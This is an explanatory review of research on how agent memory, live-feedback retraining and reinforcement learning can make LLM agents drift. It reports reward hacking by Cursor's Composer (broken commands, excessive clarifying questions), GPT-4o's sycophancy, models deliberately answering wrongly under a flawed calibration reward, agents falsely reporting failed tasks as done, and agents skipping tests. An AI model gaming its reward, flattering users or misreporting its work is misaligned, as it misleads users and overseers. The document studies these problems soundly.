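With b = 0.8 and T = 0.5, the limit is about 5. In a bank of 90 correct and 10 wrong memories, accurate grades give each correct memory a weight of e² ≈ 7.4 and each wrong one a weight of 1, so wrong memories make up 1.5% of retrievals. Inflation raises each wrong memory's weight to about 5 and the wrong memories' share of retrievals to 6.9%. If half the bank is wrong, inflation raises that share from 12% to 40%, a smaller multiple but a much larger change in what the agent reads.

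Many agents retrieve memories by similarity alone, so grades don't affect which ones they retrieve. Inflated grades can still affect how readily the model follows a retrieved memory. If the prompt shows each memory's grade, and the model follows approved examples twice as readily as rejected ones, wrongly approving a memory doubles its influence. When retrieval also depends on the grade, the two effects multiply.

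The database agent's memories affected it only through its trust in them. For each question, it retrieved the four most similar past questions and saw its own grade for each. It made errors on 32% of questions when none of the four had a wrong query graded as correct, and on 61% when all four did.

Bad memories may not explain that whole gap. Similar questions tend to be hard for similar reasons, so a question that brings up wrong queries may be one the agent would have got wrong anyway. The relationship held within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, but those levels are broad, so difficulty may still vary within each one.

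Asadolahi and colleagues also modelled the feedback from one round to the next. If p is the share of approved memories that are wrong, the agent's error rate in their model is e = 0.32 + 0.38p. Given how often it approves wrong and correct queries, the next share is

0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e))

Starting from a clean bank, p rises to 28%, then to 39%, and settles near 45%, so errors accumulate but don't take over the bank. The observed share of 42% fits the model, but this is little evidence that feedback was responsible, because the same formula also gives 42% if we insert the agent's overall error rate of 46%, whatever caused those errors.

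### Checkers that make different mistakes

An obvious remedy is to have another model check the bank. This fails if the checker approves the same wrong answers. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that a useful checker must track the truth and make errors that are unrelated to the agent's own. Let b now be the inflation in each stored score, and write the checker's error as βb + η, where β is how much of the agent's inflation the checker repeats and η is unrelated noise. Moving the stored scores part of the way towards the checker's scores can remove at most this fraction of the variance in inflation:

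(1 − β)² Var(b) / ((1 − β)² Var(b) + Var(η))

If the noise is as large as the inflation, a checker that repeats none of the agent's inflation (β = 0) can remove half of that inflation. A checker that repeats half of it can remove only a fifth, and one that repeats all of it can remove none.

The researchers tried several checkers on a bank of factual answers by Claude Haiku 4.5. Before correction, the correlation between stored scores and the truth was 0.22.

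| Checker | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the agent's inflation | Stored scores' correlation with the truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from the same model | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Checker that looks up outside evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

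Neither a stronger judge from another company nor a panel helped much. When the three GPT-5.4 models all agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Looking up evidence worked far better because it added information that the agent's own judgement lacked. Models trained on their own judgements have the same problem.

For the database agent, the researchers used signs of failure that need no answer key. They flagged a query if it crashed, timed out or gave different results when repeated. They also flagged it if it returned nothing where the question called for an answer, or if it searched for a name that wasn't in the question, which suggests the agent had copied it from an old query. About 90% of flagged queries were wrong, compared with 46% of all queries. The correction changed only the stored grades of flagged queries, not their text.

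On 1,534 questions, the agent answered 56.9% correctly with corrected memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 52.4% without memory. Self-graded memory therefore still helped, though inflated grades reduced the benefit. Correction added 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### How stored errors spread

Stored errors spread because agents imitate their memories. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this experience-following in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They gave three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, an initial bank of examples and compared rules for adding to it. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

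| What the agent adds to memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every episode | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Episodes that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Episodes that match the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Adding every episode was worse than adding none and keeping only a small bank of mostly reliable examples. The database agent was compared with an agent that had no memory at all, so the two results don't conflict.

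The effect of deleting records also depends on how good the grading is. With reliable grades, deleting records that led to poor results raised accuracy on medical records from 38.9% to 42.7%. With a language model's grades, the same rule cut accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. A simpler rule deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved in the latest period. With reliable grades, it shrank the medical memory bank from 1,012 records to 302 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Favouring recently used memories therefore did little harm in that case, but those memories are not necessarily the ones that recently led to good results.

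Deleting a faulty lesson may not undo its effects. The agent may already have acted on the lesson, and it can write the same error into a new one when it summarises those actions. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They tested an agent that stores only records of its runs and their outcomes, writes fresh guidance for each task when useful, then discards it. Across three models and three simulated environments, this agent succeeded in an average of 60% of new tasks. Agents that stored run records and reused them directly averaged 54%, and agents that stored lessons averaged 49%, whether or not they also kept run records. An agent without such a memory averaged 41%, so all these forms of memory helped on average.

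That design uses recency weighting only when the agent decides what kind of guidance to write, by comparing rewards from similar tasks with a rule much like discounted UCB. The agent does not apply the discount when it retrieves run records, because an old run can still be a good example.

Agents may also ignore the lessons they store. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, deliberately damaged stored experience and measured the effect on success. Damaging full records of past runs usually lowered success a lot, while damaging short lessons often made little difference. With ReasoningBank, which supplies only lessons, removing them lowered success on web tasks, but replacing them with garbled or irrelevant text barely did. The researchers attribute this partly to vague lessons, partly to models giving more weight to the immediate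 context, and partly to tasks that models can solve from their original training. This suggests that many false lessons would do little harm, although one that sounds sensible may be harder to ignore than garbled text.

When agents never delete their memories, early entries can matter more than recent ones. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) studied agents that answer factual questions from a store and write their answers back to it, without deleting anything. In 220 runs that began with 90% false records, 173 stores filled up with falsehoods, 39 largely cleaned themselves and only 8 ended in between. The first few steps usually determined the direction, so checking records early worked better than doing the same amount of checking later. These agents retrieved records at random, however, and retrieving them by similarity instead changed the share of stores that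 filled with falsehoods by 50 percentage points.

### Skill libraries that only grow

Some agents store skills, meaning reusable instructions or scripts, instead of episodes. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent retrieves unsuitable skills and stops improving when its library keeps growing and nobody removes the skills that don't help. In the paper's tests on hard programming problems, the first-attempt success rate started at 26% and averaged 58% in the later rounds when the system limited the number of active skills, retired those with poor results and gave the agent guidance on writing new ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that retiring skills too early did slight harm.

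*Selm* (2026) reports a similar pattern on spreadsheet tasks. Adding five skills to a library of five left accuracy at 17.5%. Accuracy rose to 30.0% after the next update, which added only two skills and marked down four. An agent with the final library reached 36.4%, compared with 30.0% for one with no skills. *SkillFlow* (2026) found that once an agent saves an incorrect skill, later tasks often inherit its flaw.

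Skills that models write for themselves may bring little benefit unless they are checked. The survey *SoK* (2026) cites a benchmark in which self-written skills lowered success by 1.3 points on average and improved only one of five configurations. Such skills have worked better where the agent could test them by running them, as in the game-playing agent Voyager.

### Lessons from luck

An accurate grade can still mislead an agent if the outcome was due to luck. In Nakayashiki's experiment, current models weighted a single chance result roughly correctly when it appeared next to a long log of past runs. The experiment also tested what happens after a model turns that result into a lesson.

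Each model read a scripted run in which an agent used either the better or the worse tool, and either succeeded or met a passing error. The model then wrote a lesson, following ReasoningBank's instructions with small changes. A fresh session of the same model saw the log, the latest result and one note, and chose a tool for the next run. The 11 models gave 90,084 answers in all. The table shows how often they chose the worse tool:

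| Note in memory | After the better tool failed by chance | After the worse tool succeeded by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant note | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Lesson from that result | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Lesson written after a request to judge the decision | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Lesson written with one instruction for all outcomes | 3.1% | 0.1% |

The last column shows no clear rise from the lesson an agent wrote after a lucky success with the worse tool. The lesson's effect was 0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.1 to 0.5), after subtracting its effect when the worse tool failed. If success simply inflated an agent's view of a tool, the column should have shown a rise. The larger error came from a failure, which led some models to abandon their better tool. An agent that did this repeatedly could fall into the hot stove effect, because it would get no new results from the tool it had dropped.

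The instructions may explain part of the difference. After a failure, ReasoningBank has the model explain why the run failed and how to prevent this in future, which presumes that something was wrong with the run. In one example, Qwen 3.8 Max advised switching to the other backup tool if the first one failed during a run. The fresh session wrongly applied this advice to its first choice in the next run. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, wrote in one lesson that a single failure was "expected variance" and advised keeping the better tool.

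Results differed widely between models. After reading the lesson from a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was 4 points in scenarios whose log included a statement that failures were independent, and 18 points in the others. Without that statement, a model could reasonably suspect that the fault was still there, so not all of the 11.6% was clear error.

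Lessons from lucky successes may still be harmful, even though their measured effect was near zero. The models read a lesson from only one success, and they could see the worse tool's poorer record in the log. An agent with no such log, or with ten lessons praising the same method, might behave differently. The measure also leaves out any harm that a note does regardless of the outcome. There was a slight sign of an effect in DeepSeek V4 Pro, which after a lucky success chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 scenarios with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note.

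The two rewritten instructions reduced the harm from chance failures without removing it. The first was to judge whether the decision had been sound given what the agent knew beforehand. The second had the same wording after successes and failures, and included a request to say so if nothing needed to change. Of the six models that had shown a clear effect, the first instruction helped three and the second helped five. Mistral Large 4 chose the worse tool between 15% and 18% of the time under the original instruction and both rewrites.

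A lesson-writer that never reacts to failure would also be a problem, because sometimes a tool really does break. The failures in Nakayashiki's experiment were all temporary, so it cannot show whether the rewritten instructions would make agents miss a lasting fault.

### Experience that goes out of date

When a tool does change, agents can make the opposite mistake and keep relying on what used to work. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar read participants from a field called "attendees" and the other from "guests". If an agent used the old field on the new version, the calendar accepted the request but saved the event without participants.

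Six models completed a task and then a similar one, either on the same version or on the other. They also did the final task without earlier experience, for comparison. In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, such as priorities from 1 to 4 without stating which was highest. Agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time because their guesses were often right. Valid experience raised success to 100%, but after a silent change, experienced agents succeeded only 23% of the time.

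Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49% of runs, while newcomers succeeded in 88% to 100%, depending on the kind of change. The 49% came from cases where the tool definition in the agent's prompt already listed the current fields or values.

Experienced agents had largely stopped checking the documentation. Before making a change, new agents searched it in every run when only the documentation listed the right fields, and in 70% of runs when the meaning of a number had changed. Experienced agents searched it in at most 6% of runs in either case, whether or not their experience was still valid. They also failed to notice their mistakes. With complete documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with a message that the task was done. An agent that graded itself on those messages would store nearly all of these failures as further successes.

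Here the agent gives too much weight to a real but earlier success after the world has changed, much as a plain average does, so this is not recency-driven drift in the strict sense. A larger step size would not help unless the agent could first detect that it had failed, because the service's reply looks the same after a failure as after a success.

Agents with more earlier experience did worse after a change. They succeeded in 46% of runs with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three and 26% with ten. The form of memory also affected the results. In tasks that required information from the earlier session, outdated experience lowered the success rate by 53 percentage points compared with valid experience when the earlier conversation stayed in the prompt. The drop was 30 points when the agent had saved a script with a note, 27 with a memory file and 20 with retrieved notes.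 Agents with notes searched the documentation more often, though Xu and colleagues did not test whether this explains the difference.

They also tested several remedies on agents with outdated experience in the conversation:

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | not tested |
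| System-prompt instruction to read the documentation | 29% | not tested |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to check the saved result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Telling agents about the update made little difference. An instruction to read the documentation worked only when it appeared next to the new request and the documentation contained the answer. In the system prompt, the instruction backfired. Agents followed it during the earlier task but almost never during the final one.

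Checking the saved result was the only remedy that helped substantially both when the documentation was complete and when it was incomplete. Agents usually made the old mistake first, then saw it and fixed it. This averaged 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about 3 for agents whose experience was still valid. A service can make this check easier by returning the saved item after each change. This raised success from 45% to 79%, although some agents did not fix returned items that were visibly wrong.

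Agents can also learn from their own memory to check saved results. When the researchers replaced the agent's earlier task with a scripted one that included this check, agents repeated the check in 84% of later runs and succeeded in 88%. When the scripted task left out the check, they checked in 17% of runs and succeeded in 58%.

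## What happens when deployment feedback retrains the model itself?

Retraining on deployment feedback can improve a model within hours, but it can also teach the model to exploit flaws in the feedback. A change to the weights can affect every user, whereas a false lesson in a memory bank affects only the tasks for which an agent retrieves it. In the best-documented failures, the main cause was a faulty reward or a model that graded its own answers, rather than overemphasis on recent results.

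### A new version every five hours

The clearest public example is Cursor's training of its Composer model on live use, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Jackson and colleagues describe a repeating cycle:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. It turns the users' responses into rewards. An edit that stays in the code counts in the model's favour, and a dissatisfied follow-up message counts against it.
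3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new version through several test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues warn that data from older versions would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps. In A/B tests, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

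Training on only the latest few hours of feedback could cause recency-driven drift when an event affects many users at once. Chance variation in individual edits matters less because it largely cancels out in a large sample. If users keep 60% of edits, the share they keep in a sample of 10,000 is typically within half a percentage point of that. But a five-hour window covers only part of the world's working day, and a new release of a popular programming library could fill it with unusual tasks. An update might then suit that window better than the next one. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy enough to need large batches, but they give no measurements of how it varies between windows.

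Cursor's earlier loop, for its Tab code-completion model, shows why a single score can be hard to interpret. Cursor reported that a new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. That is useful, but a model can also raise its acceptance rate by avoiding anything difficult.

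### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer found ways to do this. It learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty because Cursor discarded those examples. Suppose a kept edit scores 1, an undone edit scores −1 and a discarded example counts for nothing. An attempt with a success probability of p then scores 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below 50%, so a broken command is the better choice. Training can teach the model to issue broken commands without ever rewarding them, because each failed attempt makes valid commands less likely on similar tasks and broken ones more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken commands as failures.

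Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted some of these questions, since users' requests can be ambiguous. But the reward never discouraged asking too many, and the rate of edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, but a user who needs working code will notice that something is wrong, so each attempted exploit "essentially becomes a bug report". In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can also sometimes tell that it is in a simulation, and that it then tries tricks to raise its reward.

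Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want. In both exploits, it didn't. Users who received broken commands were probably dissatisfied, but the training discarded those examples. Cursor noticed the drop in editing because it was tracking the edit rate separately from the reward. Users also can't report faults they don't notice, such as a security hole in code they keep.

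A faulty reward caused both exploits. Recency did not, because a longer history scored in the same way would have taught the same habits.

Later reports add little about how the loop behaves over time. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes open-source software for a similar loop, which updates a coding agent based on whether users accept or reject its suggestions. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports strong benchmark results for a newer model, Composer 2.5, but such scores can't show how much live feedback contributed compared with other training.

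### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

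A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can change which reply training favours. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 40% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.72. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70.

The model's results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch. OpenAI finished releasing the model on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

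This case weakens the argument that real users expose cheating. Users may object to a trick that leaves them without the working code they wanted, but they may reward flattery if they enjoy it.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". "Short-term" here refers to how soon users judge a reply, whereas recency weighting depends on how old the judgement is when the model learns from it. A year-old thumbs-up for flattery is as misleading as one from today, so the cause was a faulty mix of rewards. The case also involved a single update, one of five major ones to GPT-4o in about a year, so it doesn't show what a continuous loop would do.

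### When the majority answer counts as correct

Many tasks produce no feedback from users, so some researchers have models generate their own feedback. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 64 answers to each question and treated the most common answer as correct. They then trained the model on 32 of the answers, giving each a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 if it didn't.

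Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the test questions themselves, without the answer key, raised its accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, another mathematics test. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. In some tests, trained models were more accurate than the majority vote of the original model's answers.

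Training can help a little even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose 20 of the 64 answers agree on a wrong result, 14 are correct, and 30 are scattered among other wrong results. The method mistakenly rewards the 20 and gives the 14 nothing, but it correctly gives the other 30 nothing, so almost half the rewards are right.

The danger is that training keeps making the leading answer more likely, even when it is wrong. Suppose a wrong answer starts with 40% of the probability and the right one with 35%, and each round of training multiplies the leader's odds by 1.5. After five rounds, the wrong answer has 84% and the right one 10%. After ten, the wrong answer has 97% and the right one 1%. If the right answer had started ahead, the same process would have made the model almost always correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on such a reward drives the favoured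 answer's probability towards 1, whether or not the answer is correct.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) followed this kind of training for longer, using three sets of mathematics problems. Peak accuracy on separate test problems was about double the original model's. On two sets, self-training matched training with the real answers. On DAPO, the hardest set, with more than 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the accuracy eventually reached with the real answers. It then collapsed, just as the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped. By step 1,200, the model was writing incoherent text and giving 1 as its final answer to every question.

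A model that gives every question the same answer earns the highest possible reward, because its attempts always agree. It may still be able to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so it received full reward.

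Self-confirmation caused this collapse, because the model supplied both the answers and the labels used to judge them, much like an agent that grades its own memories. Recency may have played a smaller part, since each label came from the newest version of the model. When Shafayat and colleagues used labels from the original model instead, training was much more stable and performed about as well. The fixed labels still contained mistakes, but the model could no longer change the labels by changing its answers.

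Checking accuracy against real answers on just 1% of the problems also helped, by showing when to stop training. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse through three full passes, probably because the majority answer is more often right on easy questions and the reward soon provides little further training signal.

Work since then has mostly confirmed the limit. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested several rewards based on a model's own outputs and found that all of them eventually failed, whatever the training settings. The rewards reinforced answers the model already tended to give, which helped only where those answers were usually right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes safeguards that intervene before a wrong majority becomes entrenched, but the reward still depends on the model's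 own answers. Outside evidence is more promising. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers, which can overturn a wrong majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines when the majority vote can be trusted, which is still an open question.

### How accurate rewards narrow a model

Even when every reward is correct, reinforcement learning can make a model's outputs less varied. Researchers measure variety by entropy:

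H = −Σₐ P(a) · ln P(a)

A model's entropy is zero when it always does the same thing and largest when all options are equally likely. If the coding agent patches with probability 0.8 and rewrites with probability 0.2, its entropy is 0.50.

Training usually reinforces what the model already does often. If the agent's patches do well and their probability rises to 0.85, entropy falls to 0.42, whereas if a rarer rewrite does well and its probability rises to 0.25, entropy rises to 0.56. In general, entropy falls when likely actions do better than average and unlikely ones do worse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that this pattern held through most of training, so entropy kept falling. A 2025 summary of the paper reports that in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and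 the models made 76% of their eventual gains.

Cui and colleagues fitted a formula to the relation between entropy and the test score R:

R = −a · e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted for each model. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, for example, a model with an entropy of 1 would score 0.26, and even with no entropy left it could score only 0.60. On this account, the model pays for better performance with variety and stops improving when it has none left to spend.

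This trade of entropy for accuracy can be avoided. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) added a bonus that took effect whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy recovered, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose higher than it did without the bonus. Cui's formula describes training without such intervention.

Jin and colleagues also found that the narrowing came mainly from tokens in answers that scored better than average. In this case, then, recent successes do cause a lasting change in behaviour. But the rewards were accurate, and the experiments didn't test whether newer successes counted for too much. *ENVS* (2026) explains that the narrowing also builds on itself, because each update draws its examples from a policy that the previous update has already narrowed. That paper found that an agent that operates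 a computer took less varied actions after reinforcement learning.

Jin and colleagues found that less diverse training data generally led to lower entropy, so a deployed agent could be especially prone to this if its users keep asking for similar things.

Cui's team reduced the problem by limiting the updates from the small fraction of tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to training software, reports that one version of this method raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a related version slows collapse but doesn't always prevent it. In some runs, low entropy reflected useful specialisation, so developers should interpret it alongside test results.

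### Certain of everything

A model often becomes more confident as it narrows. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers, and the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Jin and colleagues found that overconfidence was worst when they sped up the loss of entropy and milder when they slowed it.

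Ma and colleagues attribute this to the reward. They argue that a model trained only on correctness does best by putting all its probability on one correct answer. Their argument shows that this policy is one of the best, but any mixture of correct answers would earn the same reward, so a model can maximize its reward without concentrating on one answer.

Whether calibration gets worse depends on which questions are used to measure it. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are grouped by confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this error from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but raised it from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other sets of questions.

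Calibration error fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. An error of 0.37 is what a model with 63% accuracy would get if it claimed to be certain every time. By the same arithmetic, the original model's average confidence was about 93%, so training had made the model more confident. On the other question sets, accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence was unjustified. The trained model's confidence was also no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

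This is among the clearest evidence that training on success can make a model overconfident. The cause was an incomplete reward, which gave the same credit to correct guesses as to well-founded answers and ignored stated confidence. The explanation does not involve the order of the results.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to have the model state its confidence q and to train it with the reward

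C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's true chance of being right is p, its average reward is highest when q equals p. For example, with a 60% chance of being right, it earns an average of 0.36 by stating 60%, 0.27 by stating 90% and 0.20 by claiming certainty. When its confidence is accurate, the average reward is p², so a better answer always earns more.

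The table shows the expected calibration error after each kind of training:

| Trained on | Tested on | Original model | Ordinary training | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, only slightly below the 63.0% from ordinary training. But an error of 0.21 or more on unfamiliar questions is still large, so an agent calibrated on its current work could become overconfident again when the work changes.

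Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy with the same reward, from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME 2024. That test has only 30 problems, so the drop is about two problems, and the average across five mathematics tests fell by only 0.9 points. Their own method applies the correctness reward only to the answer tokens and the confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. It averaged 60.8% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for Damani's reward, and had a slightly lower calibration error.

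A badly balanced reward can also teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose. If the penalty for miscalibration counts k times as much, a model that accurately reports its probability p of being correct earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. With k = 3, this is negative whenever p is below two-thirds, so the model does better by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. The same kind of incentive led Composer to issue broken commands. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models do learn to answer wrongly on purpose on real question sets when the reward allows it. They also proved which rewards rule this out, and Damani's is one of them.

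Another obstacle is that models tend to start with a few habitual confidence values and seldom try others, which leaves training little to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first fine-tuning the model to use a wider range of values, which improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

All these methods need a trustworthy record of which answers were right. In a loop like Cursor's, the model could estimate how likely a user is to keep an edit, and the estimate could be checked against what the user did. That would calibrate its predictions of users' choices, but users sometimes keep faulty code. If majority votes supplied the labels instead, the model would learn to be confident whenever its answers agreed. If all 64 attempts gave the same answer, the model would get the full reward for reporting 100% confidence,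 even if the answer was wrong.

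## Can learning from success change an agent's values and goals?

Learning from experience can make an agent drop precautions and carry out more harmful requests, even if the experience came entirely from harmless work. But experiments haven't yet shown that a run of recent successes changes what an agent tends to pursue across situations. The clearest changes came from misleading ratings, examples that favoured action over refusal, or training that left safety out. Some of these changes disappeared once researchers removed the agent's memory.

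### The argument in four steps

The worry that success could change an agent's goals rests on four steps. In the coding agent they might look like this:

1. Users keep several rewrites in a row, so the agent's estimate of rewriting rises.
2. The agent rewrites more often, and most of its new results come from rewriting.
3. The agent drops steps that cost it reward, such as running tests or asking before it edits a shared file.
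4. The habit lasts and carries over to other work, such as handling a user's email.

Research on bandits and reinforcement learning supports the rising estimate and the narrowing of behaviour under certain conditions. Neither is a change of values, so the argument depends on whether agents drop constraints and apply the habit in new situations.

Recency weighting could particularly undermine precautions against rare failures. Suppose running the tests reduces reward by 0.05 because of the delay, and one untested edit in 200 causes a failure that reduces it by 20. The tests then prevent an average loss of 0.1 per edit, twice the reduction from the delay. But there is a 90% chance that 20 untested edits in a row cause no failures, so an agent that counts only its latest 20 results will usually conclude that the tests aren't worth running. An agent that counts 1,000 untested edits has less than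 a 1% chance of having seen no failures.

An agent that skipped the tests for this reason would have a wrong estimate, but not necessarily different goals. It might resume testing as soon as someone told it the true failure rate. If it knew the rate and still didn't treat the failures as a reason to test, its values would have changed. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that evaluators lack a standard criterion for telling goal drift from acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence arrives.

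### Giving up a tool after easy problems

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether easy successes make an agent abandon a tool it needs later. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, to write and run Python code when solving mathematics problems. One version learned through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Another learned through GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for using the tool. The weights stayed fixed after this training.

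In the test, a model solved up to five easy problems and then a hard one. Using the tool cost 0.7 and reasoning without it cost 0.2. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2, so a model that was sure to get it right gained 1.0 without the tool and only 0.5 with it. Before each new problem, the model received a summary of its past rewards and had to draw at least one lesson from them. The table gives results on 157 hard problems, by the number of easy problems that came first:

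| Model | Tool use: 0 easy | 1 easy | 5 easy | Accuracy: 0 easy | 1 easy | 5 easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.8% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% | 52.9% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 58.6% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 52.9% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 41.4% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 52.2% | 45.2% |

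After five easy problems, the GRPO-trained model used the tool on 17.2% of hard problems, down from 57.3%, and its accuracy fell by 14 points. Han and colleagues use the term "alignment tipping process" for this kind of shift from trained behaviour to whatever the environment has recently rewarded.

Giving up the tool doesn't account for all the lost accuracy. After one easy problem, the DPO-trained model used the tool almost as often as before, but its accuracy had already fallen by 9.5 points of an eventual 13.4. Something else about having an earlier problem in the prompt must have lowered accuracy, possibly the extra length. Han and colleagues report no control with unrelated text of the same length.

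The design also can't separate the effect of recency from that of priming. The history gave the models examples of solving problems without a tool, and language models tend to repeat actions that appear often in their context, as Schmied and colleagues found with Gemma 2. Varying only the order of a history that mixes examples with and without the tool would isolate the effect of recency.

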